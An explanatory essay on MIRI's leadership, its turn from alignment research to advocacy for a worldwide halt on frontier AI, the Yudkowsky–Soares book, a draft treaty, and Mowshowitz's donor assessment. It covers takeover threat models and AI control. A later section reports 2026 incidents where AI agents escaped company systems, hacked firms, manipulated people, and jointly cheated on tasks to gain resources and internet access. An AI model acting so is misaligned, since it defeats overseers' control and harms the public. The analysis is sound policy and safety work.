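# MIRI's leaders Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Zvi Mowshowitz's assessment of MIRI

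## Who leads MIRI, and why did they stop putting technical research first?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a blog mostly about AI. He has served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme that Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, created so that others would decide where to give his money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, Mowshowitz (2025) recommended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with high confidence to donors who share its view of the problem. He named Malo Bourgon and Eliezer Yudkowsky as MIRI's leaders and left out Nate Soares, who ran the institute for eight years and is now its president.

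MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff do research and public outreach that they hope will keep superintelligence from wiping out humanity. A superintelligence is an AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. They think building one now would very likely kill everyone, because people understand far too little about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend.

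For most of its existence MIRI treated alignment as a technical problem, and it specialised in agent foundations, mathematical research into how goal-directed reasoners work. One question in this field is how confident a program should be in a mathematical statement it has not yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory is little help, because it treats every provable statement as certain from the start. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, was the main author of "Logical Induction" (2016), which gives a general method for assigning such probabilities and is highlighted among his work on MIRI's *Our Team* page. His colleague Abram Demski worked on "tiling", the question of when an AI that can rewrite itself would keep its safety-relevant properties. Building a chatbot doesn't require answers to these questions, but they matter to someone who wants a reason, in advance, to trust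 a system that can outthink its makers and change itself.

### The three leaders

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's website, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later concluded that he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 he had turned the institute towards alignment, more than a decade before anyone called it that. Between 2006 and 2012 he wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. These led to the community blog LessWrong, where MIRI's staff and critics have since done much of their arguing. The institute took its present name in 2013.

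Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI. He is the main author of most of MIRI's agent foundations agenda, including a 2014 overview and the paper "Corrigibility" (2015), on AI systems that do not resist their makers' attempts to correct them. In May 2015, about a year into his work at MIRI, he succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as executive director. Krakovna (2015) welcomed the change in *MIRI's New Executive Director* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Soares introduced himself to the effective altruism community that year in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, where he cited a robotics team and two volunteer theatres as evidence of a bent for leadership.

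Bourgon is the least known of the three and has been at MIRI the longest after Yudkowsky. He joined in 2012, shortly after finishing a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph, and worked as a program management analyst until MIRI made him chief operating officer and second-in-command (MIRI, 2016).

In October 2023 MIRI announced that Bourgon had become chief executive. It had tried the arrangement from February and made it official in June. Soares moved to the new post of president, where he still helps set strategy. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, which MIRI said acknowledged the influence his views already had. Soares and Yudkowsky, who did most to form MIRI's ideas, both sit on the board, as does Edwin Evans, the previous chair. Bourgon's title differs from the one Soares held because MIRI reserves the word "director" for board members, and Bourgon is not one. Bourgon,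 Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed enough about which technical research was promising that the board gave each of them a separate budget to spend on it.

Soares described the handover as largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had run daily operations for years. He wrote that morale had been low and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths. In the past year or so, he said, wider awareness of AI had opened social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them. The change of leader is hard to separate from the change of strategy, because a researcher handed over to a manager at about the time the leadership's remaining hope moved from research to politics. Both men still had the same titles in the fundraising appeal from MIRI (2025), and a copy of the team page that Longterm Wiki took in March 2026 still lists Bourgon as chief executive.

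### The research that did not work

The loss of hope that Soares mentioned goes back to a programme begun in 2017. Agent foundations had been MIRI's main work since 2013, but its leaders had grown more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and they shifted their main effort to new engineering-heavy projects, most of them secret. Soares was most excited by an attempt to find practical foundations for an alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train nearly all modern AI. This was very ambitious, because it meant developing a different way of building AI before the usual way produced smarter-than-human AI.

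By the end of 2020, neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep their main efforts there. He wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed" in this sense. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. But he was sure the work was going too slowly, and he thought the whole field had a deadline. If somebody builds the first smarter-than-human system in fifteen years, a sound theory of alignment that takes forty will come too late, so he thought researchers on course to take forty should stop and look for a faster approach.

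The programme was mostly unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether the ideas or the work on them was bad. Demski, writing as abramdemski (2024), later said in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. He thought this slowed it significantly, though some at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, some of the slowness came from MIRI's own secrecy and is weak evidence of how fast others could go.

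The failure of their own programme did not make MIRI's leaders think better of the alternatives. Separately from that failure, they thought that most other alignment researchers were either working on questions beside the main difficulty or assuming it away. This judgement explains more of what followed than the failure does. A reader who rejects it could accept everything Soares wrote about the 2017 projects and still want MIRI to spend its next dollar on alignment research.

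MIRI found no replacement in the next two years. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 work, and others explored new ideas. The agent foundations team continued at the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. Yudkowsky and Soares debated other alignment researchers and wrote up their background views, including Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which lists reasons to expect disaster. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope that some part of his picture of the world was mistaken, and prepare to take advantage if it was.

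### Why politics came to look less hopeless

The new hope came from outside MIRI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in the following months people with no technical background began to ask whether AI might be dangerous. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023 and in March published an article in *TIME* that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reports that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That December a group of US senators invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, the Senate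 majority leader, opened it by asking each guest how likely they thought such a scenario was.

All this surprised MIRI. Gretta Duleba, its new communications manager, explained why in the comments on MIRI's (2023) leadership announcement on LessWrong. The staff were used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry, and had wrongly assumed that the general public would react the same way. People at the institute had also long believed that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite others into building it faster. By 2023 many there thought this no longer held, because so many people were already building it.

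Page views and an invitation to the Senate are evidence of attention, but they don't show that any government was ready to stop a profitable industry, and Bourgon didn't claim they did.

He set out the new plan in January 2024, in the mission and strategy update from MIRI (2024). The update starts from the claim that alignment research is very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent extinction. Recent models had worsened the outlook, since GPT-4 was more capable than some at MIRI had expected and gave less reason to hope that dangerous AI still needed many new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median guess was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52.

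Until recently, MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution, despite slow progress, because the obstacles to an enforceable international agreement are so obvious. Bourgon wrote that MIRI came to put more hope in policy because its confidence in the technical route had kept falling and the public conversation had gone better than anyone there expected. He still wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

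Bourgon's claim is modest. He considered both treaties and alignment research long shots, and ranked treaties higher. He added that groundwork laid now would be worthwhile even if politicians refused at first, because it would be available if a serious but survivable AI disaster later alarmed them. But the ranking depends on how pessimistic one is about alignment research. If someone gives that research a one-in-three chance of working in time, Bourgon has offered them no argument for preferring treaties.

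The update put MIRI's work in this order:

1. Policy: making it likelier that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can secure it.
2. Communications, mainly as a means to the first.
3. Research, including some alignment research and some in support of the other two.

Bourgon wrote only that policy and communications would "likely" rank above research. Duleba was firmer in May 2024. In the communications strategy from MIRI (2024), she ranked policy, communications and one kind of research, technical governance, above technical alignment. Technical governance studies how limits on AI development could be defined, checked and enforced.

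Two footnotes to the January update show that the staff were less united than the list suggests. In one, Bourgon reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would rather people first made human minds more capable, for instance by running them as software, and left alignment to the smarter minds that result. So they see a halt as time to develop those minds, rather than just extra time for today's researchers to solve alignment.

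The other footnote is a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's comparative advantage was research, and wanted it to hire more people for experimental work. She saw a lack of strong technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies, and thought these would be more useful than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years. MIRI deserves some credit for printing her dissent in the announcement itself.

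### What closed, what opened

The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. Senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds. They decided instead to part ways, and MIRI praised the team's record. Demski said MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and in August he still had no funding.

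The newsletter that MIRI (2024) posted on LessWrong soon drew the obvious objection in its comments: the point of a pause is to use the time, so why drop research that one would want to have ready? A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he thought it good that the field existed, and that MIRI still sponsored some other alignment work. That fairly explains a judgement about one field, but it mostly leaves the objection unanswered. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team came to think they would be better off in an organisation that believed in them. No such organisation really appeared, though a network set up on behalf of several former members applied to SFF and got relatively little funding.

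MIRI built up two others in the team's place. Thiergart and the researcher Peter Barnett started the technical governance team in early 2024. Its first tasks were to look for weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies, develop alternative standards, and answer requests for comment from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST, the EU and the UN. Duleba expanded communications, which Rob Bensinger had handled largely alone since 2014. Her plan distinguished lasting "rock" material, such as a new website and a book for general readers, from "wave" material, such as interviews and social media posts that follow the news.

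Some readers who welcomed the January update immediately questioned whether MIRI would be good at advocacy, since it had presumably recruited its people for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and advocacy takes other skills. MIRI's leaders partly agreed. Bourgon had said in the October 2023 discussion that working directly with policymakers was "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". Duleba conceded in the same discussion that the *TIME* article's wording about destroying rogue data centres by airstrike had been a mistake, because nobody involved foresaw how people would take it.

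MIRI hired new people for the new work rather than reassigning its agent foundations researchers, who left. Duleba wanted candidates who wrote superbly, argued validly and shared MIRI's outlook, and she admitted that few people meet all three conditions. For later hires she was ready to relax the last one, because she thought it was easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach great writing to someone who already agrees. She herself had managed large engineering teams at Google and then worked as a relationship counsellor. *MIRI Newsletter 124* (Stewart, 2025) introduced later recruits, including a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council and a data scientist who had contributed to research at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

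Hiring did not solve the problem, at least in the first year. Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes many false starts in writing for people less technical than MIRI's usual readers. The senior staff knew in detail how clever people in their own circle misread their arguments, while the new writers had taught hard ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring Duleba had concluded that the disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. The new website missed its 2024 launch dates, and some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published. Near the end of the year, Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky.

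MIRI's longtime leaders have mattered more in policy than the doubters expected. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI credits most of its contact with policymakers and national security officials to Bourgon, Soares and the technical governance researchers. Bourgon also testified about the race to superintelligence before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

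## What do MIRI's leaders want governments to do, and how does their book argue for it?

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted the major powers to end the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, everywhere in the world. It thought nothing less would prevent a misaligned superintelligence from destroying humanity. But Gretta Duleba, who wrote the strategy, added in a footnote that it would be tragic if people never built smarter-than-human systems, and that they should build them once they know how to do it safely.

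Duleba expected legislators' compromises to weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until it no longer worked. So she wanted policymakers to understand the danger fully, and she turned down advice to be more diplomatic. In the meantime, she made the smaller request that governments and companies set up an "off-switch", meaning the controls on computing power and the procedures that would let them stop dangerous development if they ever decide to.

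In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team turned the slogan into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The halt would stop people from making more capable AI but let them keep using systems like the existing versions of ChatGPT.

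### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They mean the title literally, as long as the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" and understand AI about as well as people do now.

Their argument starts from the claim that developers grow AI rather than design it. A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which are random at first. A training program has the model predict a piece of text, measures the error, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats this a vast number of times. Engineers write the training program but not the resulting weights, and researchers can read only a small part of what the weights encode. Nobody can fix a misbehaving model by finding the faulty line, as a programmer might with an ordinary program, or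 adjust its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that training for one thing produces drives nobody chose. Their main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for sweet food. That worked well until people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful would likewise pick up whatever drives happened to go along with helpfulness during training. Once it is far cleverer and has new options, the best way to satisfy those drives probably won't involve keeping people alive. Training on difficult tasks also rewards persistence, so they expect the AI to pursue its aims determinedly.

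Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence like this would defeat any human opposition. It might kill people without hating them, either to stop them from building a rival AI or as a side effect of using the planet for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win, but they compare humanity to a beginner who can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. Their long story about an invented AI called Sable is only one illustration of how it could happen.

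Finally, they argue that there is no second try. Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a rocket that blows up, and build a better version. This works for AI systems too weak to take over, but if an alignment method fails on a system that is strong enough, nobody survives to improve it. The method therefore has to work on the first such system, after being tested only on weaker ones. They compare this to launching a space probe that nobody can reach for repairs. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods, and that the ban has to be worldwide because one builder anywhere endangers everyone. They don't say when superintelligence will arrive, because they think it is much easier to predict where AI development leads than how soon it gets there.

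Yudkowsky is close to certain about all this. The New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) begins with him telling the reporter, at their first meeting, that there was a 99.5 percent chance of AI killing the reporter. That is very high confidence for an argument with four steps. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 66% chance. Reaching 99.5% requires almost 99.9% for every step. His record doesn't justify that much trust either. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though the reviewer fairly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

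### Would the goals be badly wrong?

Few critics deny that developers grow their models, but they disagree about how bad the resulting drives would be. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, objected in his review that evolution is a poor guide because developers, unlike natural selection, can plan. They can choose what a model trains on, test it in situations they invent, and retrain it if they dislike the result. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares moved too easily from imperfect alignment to catastrophe, since an AI with somewhat wrong values may still not want to kill anybody.

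The book contains an answer to this. A drive can look almost right in training only because the model has had few ways to satisfy it. The human taste for sweetness tracked nutrition closely while fruit and honey were the sweetest things around, but sucralose now satisfies that taste without providing nutrition. A superintelligence would have far more ways than people have to satisfy its drives without serving their intended purpose, and its developers couldn't test them all beforehand.

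Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) expected from the title that the book would be full of evidence, and complained that it offers hardly any. They have a stake in whether the book is right, because they run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their critics tell them that this work will destroy the world. (Matthew Barnett is not the Peter Barnett who helped start MIRI's technical governance team.) Scher and colleagues do cite some evidence. Current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, and users can fairly easily trick them into producing forbidden material. But Scher and colleagues give only "general intuitions" for why alignment is hard, and leave the full defence to others.

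Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably argue about a machine that doesn't exist yet without having run experiments on it, but their evidence supports a weaker claim than the one their book's title makes. Models that cheat show that training produces things developers did not want, but not that the gap between what developers want and what they get will widen until the AI has no use for people. To argue for that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on evolution, which is a single example and differs from AI training in the ways MacAskill listed.

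### Can developers learn as they go?

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, focused on the claim that there is no second try. She thought this claim depended on AI going very suddenly from manageable to overwhelming, an idea that Yudkowsky once argued for at length but the book barely defends. If AI improves gradually, developers will see many failures in systems too weak to do lasting harm and can fix the causes as they go.

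Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't depend on AI improving suddenly. Even if AI improves smoothly, some system will be the first that could win if it tried, and everything people have learned by then will come from systems that couldn't. Scher and colleagues add that the hardest problems will probably appear only once AI is that capable.

I'd put the crux elsewhere than speed.

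Lessons from the last safe system should mostly carry over to the first dangerous one if the two are nearly alike. But if the dangerous system can recognise that it could now succeed, it may behave differently for that reason alone, and years of smooth progress would not have revealed this. Neither Collier nor Harms can settle by argument alone how alike the two systems will be.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, liked most of the book. He called its first two parts the best available introduction to the risk for general readers, but thought the last part was poor and was not persuaded of the main thesis, because the book left out counterarguments he considered crucial. He works on AI control, which involves finding ways to get useful work out of AI systems that may be misaligned. If this succeeds, early systems could do much of the alignment research needed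 for later ones. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the alignment problem quickly, that stronger ones are more dangerous to use, and that it would be hard to be confident that either kind was aligned or under control.

*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Shlegeris in November 2026 as giving a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misalignment will prevent people from living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war.

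In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) review events in the year since the book was published. They report that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access.

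This fits the book's claim that training produces drives nobody chose. It also fits Collier's view, since the agents misbehaved while people could still stop them. But the authors say that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that things were much worse. Developers can only learn from mistakes they notice and admit, and doing so took about three months in this case.

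### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries demand strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters. The case for the halt therefore doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's near-certainty. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

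This is probably a better argument for a government than the one in the book, but it makes the downsides of MIRI's policy matter more. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should ask whether a policy with smaller downsides would bring it down to 1%. MIRI thinks no such policy exists, so the argument again depends on how hard alignment is.

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Governments would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only permitted techniques. Anyone could do smaller runs without approval. The ceiling is slightly lower than what companies had reached by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody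 can reliably predict that before training it.

Each country would also have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s into a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists.

Sixteen H100s, working at 8-bit precision and half their maximum speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. So a small unmonitored cluster can easily pass the first limit, but reaching the second is impractical.

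The limit on further training of models that existed before the agreement is 10²³ FLOP, which the sixteen chips would reach in 73 days by the same calculation. This is a weakness, because someone could download a powerful open model and train it past the limit with no inspector on site.

Better algorithms would weaken all these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that pace, it would fall to a hundredth in a little over four years, and the two-year run would take about a week. They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they exempt work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

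Compliance would be easiest to check at large data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the chips, and technicians could rerun a job to see whether it matched what had been declared. Slow connections between chips would also help, because with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Governments would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible while TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. To monitor research, they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organisations. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project.

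All this gives governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison supports their case only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon.

The draft treaty also looks much less safe after the hacking in the summer of 2026, because it mostly leaves existing models alone. In August 2025, its drafters saw no obvious sign that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, so they concentrated on training. They warned that once models could do such harm in use, governments would have to monitor their use as well, which is more invasive and might not be possible.

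### Reception

The drafters concede that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, and the book was an attempt to create it. It was an instant bestseller and drew praise from people as different as the television host Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a separate statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it.

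The wider public conversation was less encouraging. A 2026 podcast interview with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, opens by observing that most people had moved on to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres have so little to do with people who fear extinction from AI, and the audience laughed. Marx regards the apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound more powerful than they are. MIRI would need support from at least some of the people who already want to restrain the industry, but many of them think its central claim is advertising for AI companies.

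### The halt and Amodei's narrower steps

By the autumn of 2026 some AI companies were asking for restraint. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

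Both plans put outsiders inside AI companies, but Amodei's would let the companies keep building more powerful models, more slowly and with more checks, while MIRI's would make them stop. Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. MIRI's draft deals with the first objection by including China and checking that it complies. MIRI disagrees that companies can build AI safely. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, but he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that only this belief can justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front.

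Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading Amodei's second essay, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

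Lifland (2026) makes the more useful objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. MIRI's drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try very hard for an international deal, and he names MIRI's draft as one candidate. If China refused, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing. MIRI's draft would be of little use then, because it needs both countries to take part from the start.

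## What did Mowshowitz say about MIRI, and on what grounds?

In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) recommended MIRI to donors, although he thinks measures well short of the halt MIRI calls for could do a lot of good. He repeated the recommendation in nearly the same words in the 2025 edition.

Both guides grew out of his work for SFF. In 2021, his first round as a recommender, he struggled to find applications worth funding. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, they were consistently better, and nearly all the applicants wanted to grow. He wrote the first guide because he finally had good places to send donors who were worried about AI. The 2025 edition combines what he learned in the 2024 and 2025 rounds and includes some organisations that applied to neither.

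Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours in both years, but he says there was still "no way to do a serious investigation" of every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He tells anyone giving what is for them a large sum to do their own research, and to assume that he gave no organisation the attention it deserved unless he already knew it from elsewhere. He thinks people giving small sums should worry less, because checking also takes time.

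He gives each organisation two ratings, Funding Needed and Confidence Level. Funding Needed is his estimate of how much more money the organisation could use. Low means less than about $250,000, Medium means up to about $2 million, and High means more than that. In 2025 he reserved High for organisations that he was confident could use more money even after their SFF grants. Confidence Level is how sure he is of the recommendation. High means he has enough information to be confident that the organisation is "at least a good pick", while a lower rating often means only that he lacked the time to check. Low confidence is "still high praise", since most of SFF's applicants in 2024 did not make the guide. Half of the fourteen organisations in his 2025 AI policy group have High confidence.

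Mowshowitz silently leaves out an organisation if he thinks it is a poor use of the next dollar even within its own cause and approach, or if he expects that his full opinion wouldn't help it on balance. An absence proves little, because he also left out organisations that asked him to, or that he didn't know well enough. But this selection means every entry is likely to sound favourable, so the reasons in an entry are more informative than its tone.

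### The two entries

In both years, MIRI's entry lists Bourgon and Yudkowsky as leaders and gives both Funding Needed and Confidence Level as High. Mowshowitz names leaders partly so that readers can check they are thinking of the right organisation, and he warns that he sometimes names whoever was in charge of fundraising. So the omission of Soares isn't a judgement on him, and Mowshowitz doesn't assess Bourgon or Yudkowsky individually either.

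In both entries he describes MIRI's change of strategy and the end of its agent foundations team, and notes that research still seems to account for a large part of the budget. He calls the change "not a good sign for the world" but accepts that it reflects what MIRI believes. He says MIRI has accomplished a lot, and he strongly believes it should have the money to fight for a better future "however they think is best", even when he disagrees with its approach. He tells readers to donate "if and only if this aligns with your model and preferences".

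In 2025 Mowshowitz also called the book "at least a modest success on its own terms". He was judging how far it advanced its cause rather than how well it sold. By that standard "modest" seems about right, since the governments that would have to agree to a halt were still unwilling to do so.

He also moved MIRI from the AI policy group to a new group for organisations connected with a pause or a strong international treaty. The only other member is the Existential Risk Observatory, which is mostly the work of Otto Barten, who favours a conditional pause. PauseAI, a protest group that had its own entry in 2024, is not in the group. Donors can see from the new heading that they would be funding a campaign to stop AI development rather than general policy work.

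Neither entry contains much evidence. In his introduction to the policy group, Mowshowitz writes that he especially wants people with a record of building connections and causing "real movement", because it is so hard to tell otherwise which advocacy works. MIRI had announced its new strategy only that January, so it had little record of this kind, and his "accomplished a lot" must refer mostly to earlier work, which he doesn't specify. He gives better grounds for his views of some other organisations. He confirmed from private information that the Effective Institutions Project had helped to improve safety practices at a major AI lab, and in 2025 he rechecked his good opinion of Timaeus, an interpretability group.

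The labels aren't always reliable. In the 2025 entry on the Existential Risk Observatory, he writes that he has lowered the rating to low confidence, but the label above still reads Medium. The slip is small and understandable in a guide to dozens of organisations, but it's a reason not to rely on a one-word rating.

### Why fund people you disagree with?

Mowshowitz doesn't explain in MIRI's entry why anyone should fund an approach he disagrees with, but his general advice on giving, at the start of each guide, suggests a reason.

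Mowshowitz tells donors to rely on their own theory of what helps. He says they should fund only people who they think "advance good changes in effective ways", especially in AI policy. So a donor who wants a halt should act on that view even if Mowshowitz doesn't want one.

Mowshowitz also wants donors to reward good work after the fact. He would give people who have done exceptional work "a bunch more rope" than the expected value of their next project alone would justify, and would presume that they had reasons for choosing it. This closely fits MIRI, where people he had long respected gave up one project and chose another. He can doubt their reasons and still trust them enough to want them funded.

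Mowshowitz thinks donors create bad incentives when they ask only what their next dollar will do. If they fund only projects that are about to collapse, an organisation gains by putting its best work at risk, and one that has protected its best work gets nothing. By this reasoning, a donor shouldn't rule MIRI out merely because it could survive without the donation.

Mowshowitz dislikes making capable people justify themselves to funders repeatedly. Anonymous donors support his blog with essentially no conditions, and he says it exists because of these donors. He recommends this arrangement for individuals, but his wish for MIRI to fight "however they think is best" is much the same idea.

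Mowshowitz is equally tolerant of people who disagree with him about regulation, so his support for MIRI isn't just loyalty to people who share his fears. The Foundation for American Innovation employs Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball, and he has had many strong disagreements with both. Ball was perhaps the most important opponent of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Mowshowitz still rated his confidence in the foundation as high, partly because it can talk to Republicans in their own terms.

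This case for MIRI is weakest on its past work. In his *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* (2025), Mowshowitz writes that MIRI's early warnings "backfired spectacularly". MIRI introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major funder, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares report both in their book, among effects they now regard with ambivalence or regret. If donors should reward good results after the fact, they should count bad ones too. By MIRI's own standards, helping to start two of the companies racing to build superintelligence is about as bad a result as it could have had. Perhaps others would have started similar companies anyway, but Mowshowitz doesn't discuss any of this in MIRI's entry, even in the edition he wrote after the review.

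His advice on local knowledge also gives donors a reason to look elsewhere before giving to MIRI. He thinks the best gifts go to people whom the donor knows about and big funders don't, since the obvious good choices are probably getting money already. MIRI is 26 years old and has a bestseller, so it is not obscure. The one place he says he would send a dollar, other than to himself, is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

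### How far he disagrees

In his 2024 entry on PauseAI, Mowshowitz wrote that he very much did not think an outright pause was "anything close to our first best policy at the moment". He still thought that people who wanted a pause should say so publicly, and he was happy that PauseAI was doing so. The halt MIRI proposes is an outright pause that could last for decades, so he and MIRI appear to disagree widely.

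Mowshowitz is much closer to MIRI on the danger itself. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (September 2025), he recommended the book and called his own review of it very positive. In that review, he wrote that he would add "probably" before "dies" in the title but otherwise agreed with it. He thinks it "highly unwise" to build superintelligence under anything like present conditions.

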